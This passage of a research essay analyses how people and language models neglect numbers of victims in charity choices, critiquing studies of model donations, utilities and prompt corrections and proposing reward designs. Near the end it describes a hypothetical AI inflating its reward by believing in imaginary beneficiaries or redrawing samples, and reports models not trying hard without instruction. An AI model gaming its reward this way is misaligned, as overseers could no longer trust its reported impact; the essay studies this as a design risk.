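Better data could at least narrow the range of plausible explanations. The easiest to collect are joint evaluations, in which people compare options side by side. A system can learn little from equal gifts to separate appeals, but a choice between two rescues that cost the same and are described in equal detail, but save different numbers of people, directly tests whether people prefer to save more lives.

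Joint evaluation isn't neutral, though, because placing "one" beside "eight" draws attention to the number, just as a photograph draws attention to a face. Ghafouri and colleagues describe older experiments in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher score when they rated both. Neither choosing nor rating simply reveals a value that people already held.

Researchers could also collect judgments after people have had time to reflect. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system in which a language model asks people to explain their judgments, suggests what they may be relying on and offers other considerations. They tested it in two small studies with 30 participants in all, nine of whom judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The resulting reward models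 predicted each person's later answers 9% to 12% more accurately than models built without the reflective dialogue. The studies therefore support reflection as a way to learn what someone thinks, but they cannot show that the person's reflective view is the right one to follow.

The most direct method is to ask people how numbers should count. Asking whether everyone counts equally is not enough, because Taurek could say yes and still toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. The questions would have to be specific, such as how many people a rescue with a one-in-three chance of success would have to save to be as good as saving 100 people for certain. Many people have never considered this and may make up an answer on the spot.

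Researchers could teach people a rule for making choices before collecting their choices as data. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that people trained to judge by a particular rule on one task gave more useful data on another task. But if the rule is that every life adds the same value, the system will learn the researchers' view of how much each life counts.

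These sources may well disagree. Suppose the same donors give equal amounts to separate appeals for one child and for eight, choose the eight 90% of the time when they see both, and say that eight lives are worth eight times as much as one. If the system treats the gifts as values and β is 1, it will find that the eight are worth 0, 2.2 or 7 units more than the one, depending on which source it uses. Averaging the three would be another choice of weights, with no better justification.

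*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which human biases a model should keep is an ethical question, and considers keeping those that work well in the world. Applying that test to rescues requires a measure of success, and using the number of lives saved already assumes that numbers should count. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a system overrides people's choices, but accepting every choice is not neutral either, because it treats whatever drew donors' attention as part of what they value.

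## Tests of the same effects in language models

Language models have learned from human writing and ratings, so researchers can test directly whether the models neglect numbers. In the largest study, Raiyan tested 16 models on versions of the donation experiments that psychologists had run on people. Other researchers have asked models to choose between numbers of lives, to rate how outcomes would feel, or to predict the emotions of people from different groups.

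### Sixteen models and an imaginary five dollars

Raiyan tested models from nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, in March and early April 2026. The ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers. In the first seven, a model read that it had just earned $5 for a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. In the basic comparison, it then read either Rokia's appeal or the famine figures, without photographs. The wording was either almost exactly what Small and colleagues had used or one of four variations on it.

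After naming an amount, the model rated its own reactions. In the first seven experiments, it answered five questions, such as how upsetting the situation was, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the last three, where the money was for medical treatment, it gave ten ratings from 1 to 7, half for distress (such as "worried") and half for empathic concern (such as "compassion"). The model produced these ratings as text on request, and they are no evidence that it felt anything.

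Raiyan asked each question several times at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At 0, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at 0.7 its answers can vary. Four experiments tested ways to weaken the preference for one child, and the other six measured how models respond to description, number and distance.

### One child against the famine figures

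In Experiment 1, with 3,726 answers, models gave an average of $4.06 to the one child and $3.79 in response to the famine figures, a Cohen's d of 0.223. But the models differed greatly, as these ten show:

| Model | One child | Famine figures | d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
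| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the child, and two, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1, gave significantly less. If we treat each model as a single participant, the average gap is 30 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from −12 to 73 cents. The results vary too much between models to establish that language models in general favour one child.

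Raiyan says in one place that the pooled d is about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley found for single human victims, and in another that it is close to 0.10. Neither comparison is very informative, because d divides the gap by the spread within each group. In a human experiment, some people give nothing and others give everything, so the spread is wide. A model that answers the same question repeatedly tends to give similar answers, so even a tiny gap can produce a large d. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a d of −0.30 because it gave the child five cents less.

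In dollars, the models' pooled gap was 27 cents out of a maximum of $5. The original human experiment, with the same maximum, found a gap of $1.66, and the large replication found almost none.

The headline averages also do not match Raiyan's own breakdown by temperature. At temperature 0, models gave $3.62 to the child and $3.32 for the figures, and at 0.7 they gave $3.52 and $3.40. An overall average cannot exceed both of its parts, so the headline $4.06 must come from some other weighting. Counting every model equally does not reproduce it, because that gives $3.98 and $3.68. At temperature 0.7, which supplied three-quarters of the answers, the effect size d was only 0.096.

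Experiment 3 tested whether the models' preference for individuals over statistics depends on how a prompt introduces the subject. Before the appeal, models read one of three introductions: that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, that people react less strongly to statistics than to individuals, or that favouring individuals is irrational and the model should be consistent. The effects were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.27 respectively, and chance could easily explain the differences. The third introduction raised gifts overall but left a similar gap between individuals and statistics.

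### Repeated answers and reversed results

Some results for single models change direction with temperature:

| Effect of one child (d) | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Raiyan suggests that GPT-5.2 may have learned conflicting aims, to be helpful and to be fair, and that temperature determines which one prevails. A simpler possibility is that models gave the same answer each time they saw the same wording. At temperature 0.7, 13 of the models gave 50 answers to each kind of appeal, ten for each of five wordings. The average of 50 whole-dollar answers can be any multiple of two cents, yet all 26 averages are multiples of 20 cents, as we would expect if all ten answers to each wording were the same.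 For GPT-OSS-120B, answers of $2, $2, $2, $3 and $5 to the five famine texts, each repeated ten times, reproduce both its average of $2.80 and its d of 2.64.

A model that gives the same answer in all ten random runs should nearly always give that answer at temperature 0 too. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the child $5 every time at temperature 0.7 and an average of $3.80 at temperature 0. The ten runs may therefore not have been independent, for example because the service hosting the model returned a stored answer instead of generating a new one. Whatever the cause, 100 answers from a model seem to contain only about ten separate pieces of information, so the very small p-values in this experiment overstate the evidence.

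There are so few separate answers that a single wording can decide a result. Claude Opus 4.6's d of −0.68 at temperature 0 is consistent with just one change, an answer of $2 instead of $3 to one of the five wordings about a child. The largest result in the study, for Kimi K2.5, comes from only 35 answers, compared with 130 for most models.

Small changes in a prompt can distort the results of other moral tests too. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that OpenAI's reasoning models were more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save several in the trolley problem. The original prompt named the dilemma without describing it and asked for advice. With wording that avoided both problems, GPT-4o chose to save the larger number 99% to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did.

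Raiyan's study also tested models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There seems to be no published test of how victim numbers affect models released since mid-2026. The results for each model are best treated as a record of how that version behaved in spring 2026.

### Whether training on ratings strengthens the effect

Raiyan concludes that training on human ratings amplifies the preference for an identified victim. To test this, we would compare a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, with an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The study has two such pairs, both from Meta's Llama 3 family.

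In the larger pair, d rose from 0.47 in the base model to 1.38 in the tuned one, mainly because the tuned model's answers varied less. The gap in dollars barely changed, from 86 cents to 99 cents. At temperature 0.7, the gaps were 75 and 80 cents. The tuned model gave the child the $5 maximum every time, so its gap might have been wider without that limit. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether tuning amplified the effect.

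The smaller pair is uninformative because the tuned version gave $5 to everyone and the base version often failed to answer in a usable format. Raiyan also points out that GPT-OSS-120B showed a much larger effect than GPT-OSS-20B, but both are instruction-tuned, so they differ in size rather than in whether they were tuned. Raiyan acknowledges that tuning can change more than the influence of ratings.

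A study of money suggests that models can learn to respond weakly to quantity before any such tuning. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts from 20 pence to £12. They described each model's ratings with the curve

rating = β × amount^ρ,

where β sets the scale and ρ works like the scope elasticity in the environmental surveys, from 0 for no response to quantity to 1 for a proportional one. When models saw one amount at a time, ρ lay between 0.01 and 0.37 for the nine tuned models. The tenth, a base version of Llama 3.1, had a ρ of about 0.07. It had no tuned twin in the study, and Marks and Vollberg treat the result as preliminary. Still, ratings cannot be the only source of a flat response if a model without that training shows one.

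### More victims and more detail

Experiment 7 varied the number of hungry children in six steps, from one child to three million. Average gifts fell from $3.29 to $2.38, a drop of 28%, or about 14 cents for each tenfold increase. Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but it is closer to compassion fade, because the experiment varied the number in need and did not compare rescues of a fixed size.

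The number of children explained only about 6% of the variation in gifts overall, but 33% for Llama 3 70B and none for Granite 3.3 or Qwen3-235B. Much of the variation therefore depends on which model is answering.

The experiment also changed more than the number of children. In Raiyan's example, the single child is six-year-old Amara, while the 100,000 children have no names, so some of the fall in gifts may come from the missing name. But Raiyan reports that gifts declined fairly steadily as the number grew, and a missing name cannot explain a fall from one unnamed group to a larger one. Adding a comparison, such as enough children to fill a large football stadium, raised gifts to the two largest groups but did not remove the decline.

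Raiyan argues that a rational donor should give more as the number of victims rises. This does not follow, for models or for human donors, when $5 buys the same amount of food in each case, although giving less as the number rises is harder to defend. The $5 limit also prevented any model from giving three million times as much.

Experiment 8 adapted Kogut and Ritov's comparison of one sick child with eight, using four levels of description and 8,275 answers. These are the averages at the two extremes:

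| Description | One child | Eight children |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $3.33 | $3.13 |
| Full life story | $3.60 | $3.59 |

A full description raised the models' gifts to one child by about 27 cents and to eight children by about 46 cents. The singularity effect would be a larger increase for the single child. The models gave practically the same amount to one fully described child as to eight, similar to what people did in the large replications. But the models' result is weaker evidence of neglecting numbers than the human result, because Raiyan's appeals did not say that the same total would save either one child or eight. A model could have assumed that treating eight children costs eight times as much.

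Raiyan also tests whether distress explains why described children receive larger donations. Distress ratings could account statistically for 27% of the effect of description, and ratings of empathic concern for 6%. But a language model writes its answer in order, and the required format put the donation before the ratings, so the written ratings could not have influenced the amount. The same internal process may still have shaped both.

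Experiment 9 added details about a single child one step at a time. Adding the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents, the largest increase at any step. Adding gender, a name and a home town then lowered it to $3.27, and a full life story brought it back to $3.62. Raiyan proposes that a list of attributes makes a child seem like an entry in a database.

Raiyan describes the barest appeal as mentioning only "a person in need". If so, the increase at the first step has a simple explanation, because adding an age of seven would have revealed that the person was a child. But in the appendix, the barest version already mentions "a child", which would leave the increase unexplained.

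Vivid details can also change models' judgments outside charity. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a scenario about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Mentioning sleepless nights and anxiety completely reversed the preference of some GPT-4 and Claude models. Some models also reversed completely when the scenario spelled out the consequences of each choice, whereas people shifted only moderately. Those models may overreact to whatever a prompt emphasises, whether a feeling or an outcome.

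### Distance and group membership

In Experiment 10, the children lived in the Appalachian region of the United States, in Moldova, or in Mali and its neighbours. Raiyan treats these places as the near, middle and far locations for a presumed American reader.

| Average gift | Appalachia | Mali and neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|
| One described girl | $4.08 | $3.80 |
| Statistics | $2.88 | $2.80 |

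Distance changed donations by 28 cents for the described girls and 8 cents for the statistics. In Padua and Israel, by contrast, identifying a victim had removed the effect of distance. Raiyan attributes the models' preference for nearby girls largely to GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the American girl and $2.76 to the Malian one. If all 16 models count equally, that $1.77 gap accounts for about 11 of the 28 cents, so other models must also have contributed.

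The preference for a described girl over statistics was far larger here than in Experiment 1, with d between 0.99 and 1.26, possibly because of the texts used. Each prompt asked for money towards "the medical treatment described below". The appeals for one girl describe a patient who may die without treatment, while the statistics report poverty, hunger and untreated illness but no particular treatment. A model that gave less for the statistics could have been responding to this difference in what the money would do.

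Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, studied group membership more systematically. They told a model that it was, for example, a white person, showed it one of 6,050 real accounts of emotional events, such as feeling sad after a job rejection, and asked how intensely the person in the account felt the emotion. They changed only the identities given to the model and that person, so they could compare predictions within and across groups.

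Three of the four models generally predicted stronger emotion within racial, national and religious groups than between them. The gap was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.73 for race, 2.40 for nationality and 1.97 for religion in the basic version of the test. In the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.66, 0.33 and −0.19, and the gaps for nationality and religion were sometimes close to zero or negative when the prompt changed.

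These scores may make the differences look larger than they are. Hou and colleagues first averaged each pair of identities over thousands of events, then divided the differences by the spread among those averages. If the averages are close together, a gap of a fraction of a point on the 100-point scale can count as two units. The task also assigned the model an identity and asked it about someone's feelings, but gave it no chance to help. A model might predict that a white person would underestimate a Black person's sadness and still recommend equal aid for white and Black people.

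### Choices between numbers of lives

When models compare quantities directly, they respond to them more. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. From many such choices they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more reliably a model chooses it. For a given kind of life, such as people from one country, the utility of N lives often fitted

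U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where a measures the response to number and b depends on whose lives they are.

This is the logarithmic rule described earlier, fitted to a model's answers. When a is positive, the model ranks saving eight people above saving one, but each tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount, 2.3a. This pattern differs from Raiyan's results, where gifts stayed level in Experiment 8 and fell in Experiment 7.

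The curve may reflect both how much the model values the options and how clearly it distinguishes them. Suppose a model values each life equally but sometimes picks the wrong option when two numbers look similar. It would choose ten lives over one more reliably than 1,000,009 over 1,000,000, and a logarithmic curve could fit those choices. Risky choices would help to separate the two explanations. Mazeika and colleagues found that, in larger models, the utility of a gamble came close to the average utility of its possible results, which supports interpreting the fitted utilities as values. But those tests covered outcomes in general, so they do not settle how models value additional lives.

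The formula also produced a much-discussed result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

N(US) ÷ N(Japan) = exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) ÷ a).

When a is small, the model responds weakly to number, and even a slight preference between countries produces a large exchange rate. If b differs by 0.5 between two countries, the rate is 1.6 when a is 1 but about 12 when a is 0.2. Some of the apparent contempt for American lives could therefore be insensitivity to how many lives are at stake.

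The preference between countries may come from the format of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries on a scale with or without a neutral midpoint. The model favoured some countries when there was no midpoint, but consistently rated all the lives as equal when there was one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their values and offered "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. The models chose one of these two between 48% and 100% of the time. Researchers who force a choice between one life and eight should check whether a model would otherwise decline to rank them, as Taurek would.

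Vision-language models can respond less to the number of lives at stake when they see a dilemma as an image than when they read it as text. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models dilemmas in which acting would sacrifice some people to save others. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. When Llama 3.2 90B read the dilemmas as text, its probability of acting rose from about 0.1 at the worst ratio to 0.6 at the best. When it saw the same dilemmas as images of a simple game world that included the text, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35.

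Models could read the words in the images, and they still responded to numbers when they captioned the image first, so the image itself seems to matter. Models may reason less well from images. Yang and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model was more consistent between text and images than a smaller one, which fits this explanation. The result also resembles the idea that vivid pictures crowd out numbers in people, but simple game graphics are much less moving than a photograph of a starving child.

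Marks and Vollberg's study of money tests the effect of comparison most directly, because they presented the same amounts to the same models in three ways. The table shows two models that they tested in all three ways.

| How the model saw the amounts | ρ | Increase in rating for ten times the money |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each alone | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| Each in turn, with its earlier ratings visible | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times |
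| All together | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times |

A model that rates £1 alone has nothing to compare it with, like a donor who sees only one appeal, so its rating may already use most of the scale. When the amounts appear together, it can rate them in proportion. If the same is true of ratings for numbers of victims, a flat response to separate appeals is weak evidence of how a model would rank them. The study used money, however, and a model may more readily treat £10 as ten times £1 than ten deaths as ten times as bad as one.

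### What a stated donation shows about an agent

The models Raiyan tested had no money and gave nothing up. In all but the first experiment, Raiyan also instructed them to answer naturally and honestly "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction may be predicting what a human participant would give. It could have learned about Rokia from the many published accounts of the original study, in which case its answer might reflect psychologists' reports about people more than any preference of its own.

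Even a sincere rating may not determine what a model chooses. Marks and Vollberg had their models choose between a sure sum and a gamble with the same amounts. Five of the nine tuned models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Yet their separate ratings had barely changed with the size of a prize. The ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the sums of money did.

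*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models first chose between outcomes, such as saving a given number of people of one nationality or another. Rankings based on these choices correctly predicted 94% of further choices. The same models then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations after reading that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without being told what was at stake.

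Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. A direct instruction to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best. They also did worse when winning would fund something harmful. A model's answers may therefore consistently favor saving one group over another without the model putting any more effort into saving that group.

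Models' preferences seem to affect some of their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences carried over to their donation advice and to which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence and quality are different measures, so an agent might give up sooner on a cause it ranks low but write equally well for every cause while it works.

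Direct questions may also make models look more generous than they are in practice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard questions about sharing with choices in strategic games, where the result depends on what both players do. The models' answers implied more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than their choices in the games did.

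The amount a model says it would donate is most informative about similar situations, such as when a user describes a single appeal and asks how much to give. If a model recommends $4.72 after reading about one child and $3.12 after reading about a famine, users may follow those recommendations, even if the model would spend its own budget differently. An agent that distributes aid may compare requests, look up costs and keep a record of earlier grants, and each of these could change how it responds to the number of people in need.

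Researchers could test for these effects by letting agents distribute a fixed fund among requests with the same cost per person, varying the number of people and the amount of description separately. They would need many different wordings, because ten identical answers provide no more evidence than one. They could then measure where the money went and how many people it reached, without asking the agents how they felt.

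## Design choices that could correct the distortions

The best-tested corrections for the neglect of numbers are changes to a language model's prompt. AI companies also write principles about harm into training documents, but there is little evidence on how these principles affect a model's response to numbers. The remaining ideas would change the reward of an AI that nobody has built, so for now we can only check them by calculation.

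### Telling a model how to reason

*Chain-of-thought* is reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. In Experiment 6, Raiyan tested whether chain-of-thought would weaken models' preference for one described child over famine figures. The models gave 8,238 answers after receiving either no instruction about reasoning or one of three different reasoning instructions.

| What the model had to think about | One child | Famine figures | Gap | d |
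|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| The situation and the gift's impact, step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled the gap between gifts to the child and gifts in response to famine figures. Reasoning about lives per dollar removed the gap, raising gifts to the child by 15 cents and gifts in response to the figures by 40 cents. This second result is better than anything Small and colleagues achieved with people. In their work, doing sums reduced people's gifts to Rokia without increasing gifts to anyone else.

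Raiyan suggests that step-by-step reasoning backfires because each sympathetic sentence makes another one more likely, but has not checked this against the models' written reasoning. The explanation is also open to doubt because the step-by-step instruction told models to consider how many people they could help and how to use charitable dollars most effectively, so two instructions with much the same content had opposite effects. The answer format also put the donation first, so a model that followed it closely may have named an amount before writing any reasoning. In that case, the instruction worked as a hint about which answer was wanted.

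Individual models also varied widely around the averages. With the step-by-step instruction, d was 6.37 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, which gave the child $5 almost every time, and −1.10 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Raiyan advises developers to put a similar instruction in a model's *system prompt*, the standing directions it receives before any request. The suggested wording covers impact per dollar, the number of beneficiaries and cost-effectiveness. Raiyan did not test this wording, which overlaps with both the instruction that widened the gap and the one that closed it. A developer would need to test the exact wording on the kind of request the model will handle.

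After the most successful instruction, models still gave about as much for one child as for millions of people, so closing the gap does not show that they had begun to take account of numbers. To find that out, Raiyan would have had to test the instruction with different numbers of victims.

### Comparisons, sums and lessons

A designer could instead show the model both causes at once. In Experiment 4, models shown only one appeal gave $2.94 if it described the child and $2.78 if it presented the figures, an effect size (d) of 0.14. Raiyan reports that joint evaluation halved this to 0.07. But the 0.07 compares models shown only the child with models shown both causes, so it does not measure how strongly a model favors the child when shown both.

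A shared budget measures that preference directly. With $5 to divide, models gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to a general fund for the food crisis, and kept $1.31. (These amounts add up to $5.06, a larger discrepancy than rounding would explain.) Rokia received about two-thirds of the money they gave away. The $1.19 gap is not comparable with the 16 cents in separate evaluation, because here a dollar given to one cause could not go to the other. Still, the split is hard to call a correction, since it favored Rokia.

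This may not have been a fair test of side-by-side comparison, because neither option stated how many people a dollar would help. When Marks and Vollberg showed models several sums of money together, the models' ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. A comparison between one child and eight, at the same cost and with equally detailed descriptions, might succeed where Raiyan's did not. The main practical weakness of side-by-side comparison is that requests for aid often arrive one at a time, so somebody has to choose what to compare them with.

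Experiment 5 used the exercises that Small and colleagues had used on people. Models gave the child $2.84 after doing five sums and $3.35 after describing their feelings about things like a newborn kitten. The choice of exercise made little difference to gifts for the famine figures. Experiment 5 had no group without an exercise, but models that did no exercise gave the child $2.94 in Experiment 4 and $3.00 in Experiment 6. So describing feelings seems to have raised gifts more than doing sums lowered them. In people, the difference seems to have come mostly from the sums lowering gifts.

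In Experiment 2, Raiyan taught some models about the bias, using nearly the same lesson that Small and colleagues had given their donors. The models' gifts to the child did not change, but their gifts in response to famine statistics fell by $0.18, so the gap grew from $0.36 to $0.54. Raiyan compares this to the human result, but the human donors gave less to the child, Rokia, and did not change their gifts in response to statistics. Only GPT-OSS-20B responded as a teacher might hope, giving less to the child and no less in response to the statistics.

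Raiyan also reports that models correctly identified the effect 94.5% of the time and concludes that they knew about the bias but failed to act on it. However, the question was easy, because it named the identifiable victim effect and asked whether the model was aware of it.

Raiyan's summary of these corrections does not always match the results.

| Correction | Change in d, according to the summary | What the results show |
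|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about lives per dollar | 0.15 to −0.05 | The same |
| Side-by-side comparison | 0.14 to 0.07 | The two figures measure different things |
| Doing sums | 0.51 to 0.08 | The 0.51 is not a baseline, because every model did an exercise |
| Lesson about the bias | 0.35 to 0.19 | The gap grew |

In describing the lesson, the summary seems to have combined the gap in dollars before the lesson with the size of the fall in gifts for the figures. Raiyan's breakdown by temperature supports this reading. Across models with and without the lesson, d was 0.44 at temperature 0 and 0.47 at 0.7. Those values would be very unlikely if d had been 0.35 without the lesson and 0.19 with it.

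Reasoning about lives per dollar was the one correction that clearly worked, but the result needs to be replicated. It changed the gap between the child and the figures by 25 cents, only slightly more than the gap varied between experiments with no correction. That uncorrected gap should have been the same each time, but it was 36 cents in Experiment 2, 16 cents in Experiment 4 and 17 cents in Experiment 6, a range of 20 cents.

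### Written principles

A principle used in training could affect everything a model does, whereas a prompt affects only one conversation. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a long description of the values it wants them to have. That description, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), lists eight considerations for deciding how much weight a possible harm deserves. One is "The breadth of the harm and how many people are affected", and it adds that "widescale societal harms are generally worse than local or more contained ones". The others include how likely and how severe the harm is, whether the people concerned consented, and how vulnerable they are, but not how vivid the harm is.

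This makes the number of people affected relevant but doesn't specify how much it matters. A model could follow the principle whether it valued lives on a linear, logarithmic or bounded scale. The list also concerns harms that Claude might cause or assist, not how to divide aid among people already in trouble. A model could respect every item and still recommend giving more to help one child than to relieve a famine.

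OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, including harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes "accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions", and care means "attending to the circumstances of those affected". The consequences presumably include the number of people affected, but neither phrase specifies how a model should compare one person with eight.

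The new Spec is more definite about what a model should do when it disagrees with a user. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what somebody really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point, but the user decides. Similarly, if a donor has picked an appeal for one child, the model could mention that the same sum would pay to rescue eight, then help with whichever the donor prefers. This would correct an oversight without overruling a donor who agrees with Taurek. The approach offers less guidance to an agent that has to distribute a fund by itself.

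Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. Examples about numbers could easily have the same fault, since almost any model will judge a million deaths worse than one. In the useful training cases, a vivid description favors one choice and a moderately larger number favors the other.

Training also has to make a model follow the principle. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) provides some evidence on what helps, from Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting.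 Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The narrowest training therefore carried over worst, and none of these experiments was about counting people. A company that trained a model to count people in charity appeals would have to check whether the model also counted them when ranking hospital patients or reviewing safety complaints.

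A correction might also teach a model too broad a lesson. Askell and colleagues worry that a model required to always recommend professional help, even when this did not serve the user, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This is one reason they prefer to explain their principles rather than impose rules. A blunt rule to always favour the larger group could similarly teach a model that individuals do not matter.

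### Adding up everyone the AI believes in

For an AI whose reward depends on its beliefs about people, the most direct repair is to score each person separately and add up the results. Suppose the AI thinks that person i exists with probability qᵢ, and that a plan would improve how this person feels by gᵢ points. The plan's score is

S = q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + … + q_N g_N.

In the flood example, where the AI is certain that everyone exists, housing the 10,000 displaced people scores 90,000 and rescuing the woman on the roof scores 14. The sum would also stop the AI from gradually learning to disregard totals, because the reward would grow with the number of people it helped.

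The weakness of this repair is that the AI can change its beliefs more easily than it can change the world. If it convinced itself that a radio broadcast had comforted 50,000 people by 2 points each, it would score 100,000, more than for housing the 10,000 displaced people, even if nobody had listened. Under the old rule, an invented crowd scored no higher than one vivid thought, so the repair rewards self-deception far more.

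Designers could reduce the danger by separating the part of the AI that forms beliefs from the part that receives rewards. They would train the first part only to predict what the AI's sensors and incoming reports will show. If that part came to believe in an imaginary audience, it would make wrong predictions, and training would correct the belief. But some beliefs about distant people are never tested against evidence, and the AI might learn to seek successes where nobody can check them. Occasional visits by independent inspectors would help, and would also offer some protection against people who invent victims to attract aid.

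### Scoring a random sample

The sum takes a lot of computation when there are millions of people, but the AI can approximate it from a small random sample. It can estimate how much a plan would help each person in the sample, then multiply the average by the size of the whole group.

Suppose it draws 20 of the 10,000 displaced people. Their average gain from housing is 9 points, and the gains have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3 points, an invented figure. The estimated total is 10,000 × 9 = 90,000, and its standard error is

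10,000 × 3 ÷ √20 = 6,700.

With a sample of 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76,000 to 104,000. Even the low end is over 5,000 times the woman's gain. The AI has to imagine only those 20 people, which a person could do in a few minutes, and it accounts for the size of the whole group by multiplying the sample's average by the number of people in the group.

The size of the group hardly affects the relative error. As in an opinion poll, a sample of 20 people from ten million would give an estimate about as accurate as a sample of 20 from a much smaller group. To halve the error, the AI would need to sample 80 people.

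Sampling works less well when two groups are nearly the same size. If the AI compares 10,000 people with 9,500 who would gain equally, and draws 20 from each group, it will choose the smaller group about 31% of the time. Drawing about 230 from each would reduce this to 5%. A small sample can also miss a rare but urgent need. If ten of the 10,000 people will die without insulin, a sample of 20 will include none of them 98% of the time. Where a list of patients exists, the AI should sample them separately from everyone else and scale up each sample's result by the size of its group.

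A larger sample will not fix a biased estimate. Suppose the AI has learned about people from online video and underestimates by 2 points how much each person who rarely appears there would gain. Its total for 10,000 such people will be 20,000 points too low, however many of them it samples. If the AI chooses the sample, it can keep redrawing until it gets a particular answer, so a separate program should choose the names.

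### Attention without extra weight

A random sample ignores salience, but salience is sometimes useful. A scream, for example, deserves a quick look. The single-thought reward goes wrong by using arousal both to direct the AI's attention and to multiply the value of what it finds. A designer could keep arousal's effect on attention and remove its effect on value.

Statisticians correct for uneven attention by dividing each observation by the probability of making it. Suppose half of the AI's glances fall on the woman on the roof, and the other half are spread evenly over the 10,000 displaced people, so each of them has a probability of 0.00005. A glance at the woman then counts as 14 ÷ 0.5 = 28 points, and a glance at an average displaced person as 9 ÷ 0.00005 = 180,000. The average over many glances is

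0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 180,000 = 90,014,

which is exactly the total for everyone. The woman gets 10,000 times as much attention as anyone else and no extra weight.

This correction makes the estimate noisier. After 20 glances, the standard error is about 22,000, more than three times that of the random sample. The method also fails for anyone the AI has zero probability of looking at, so everyone would need some minimum chance of attention, including people known only from a line in a report.

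### Removing the gain from looking away

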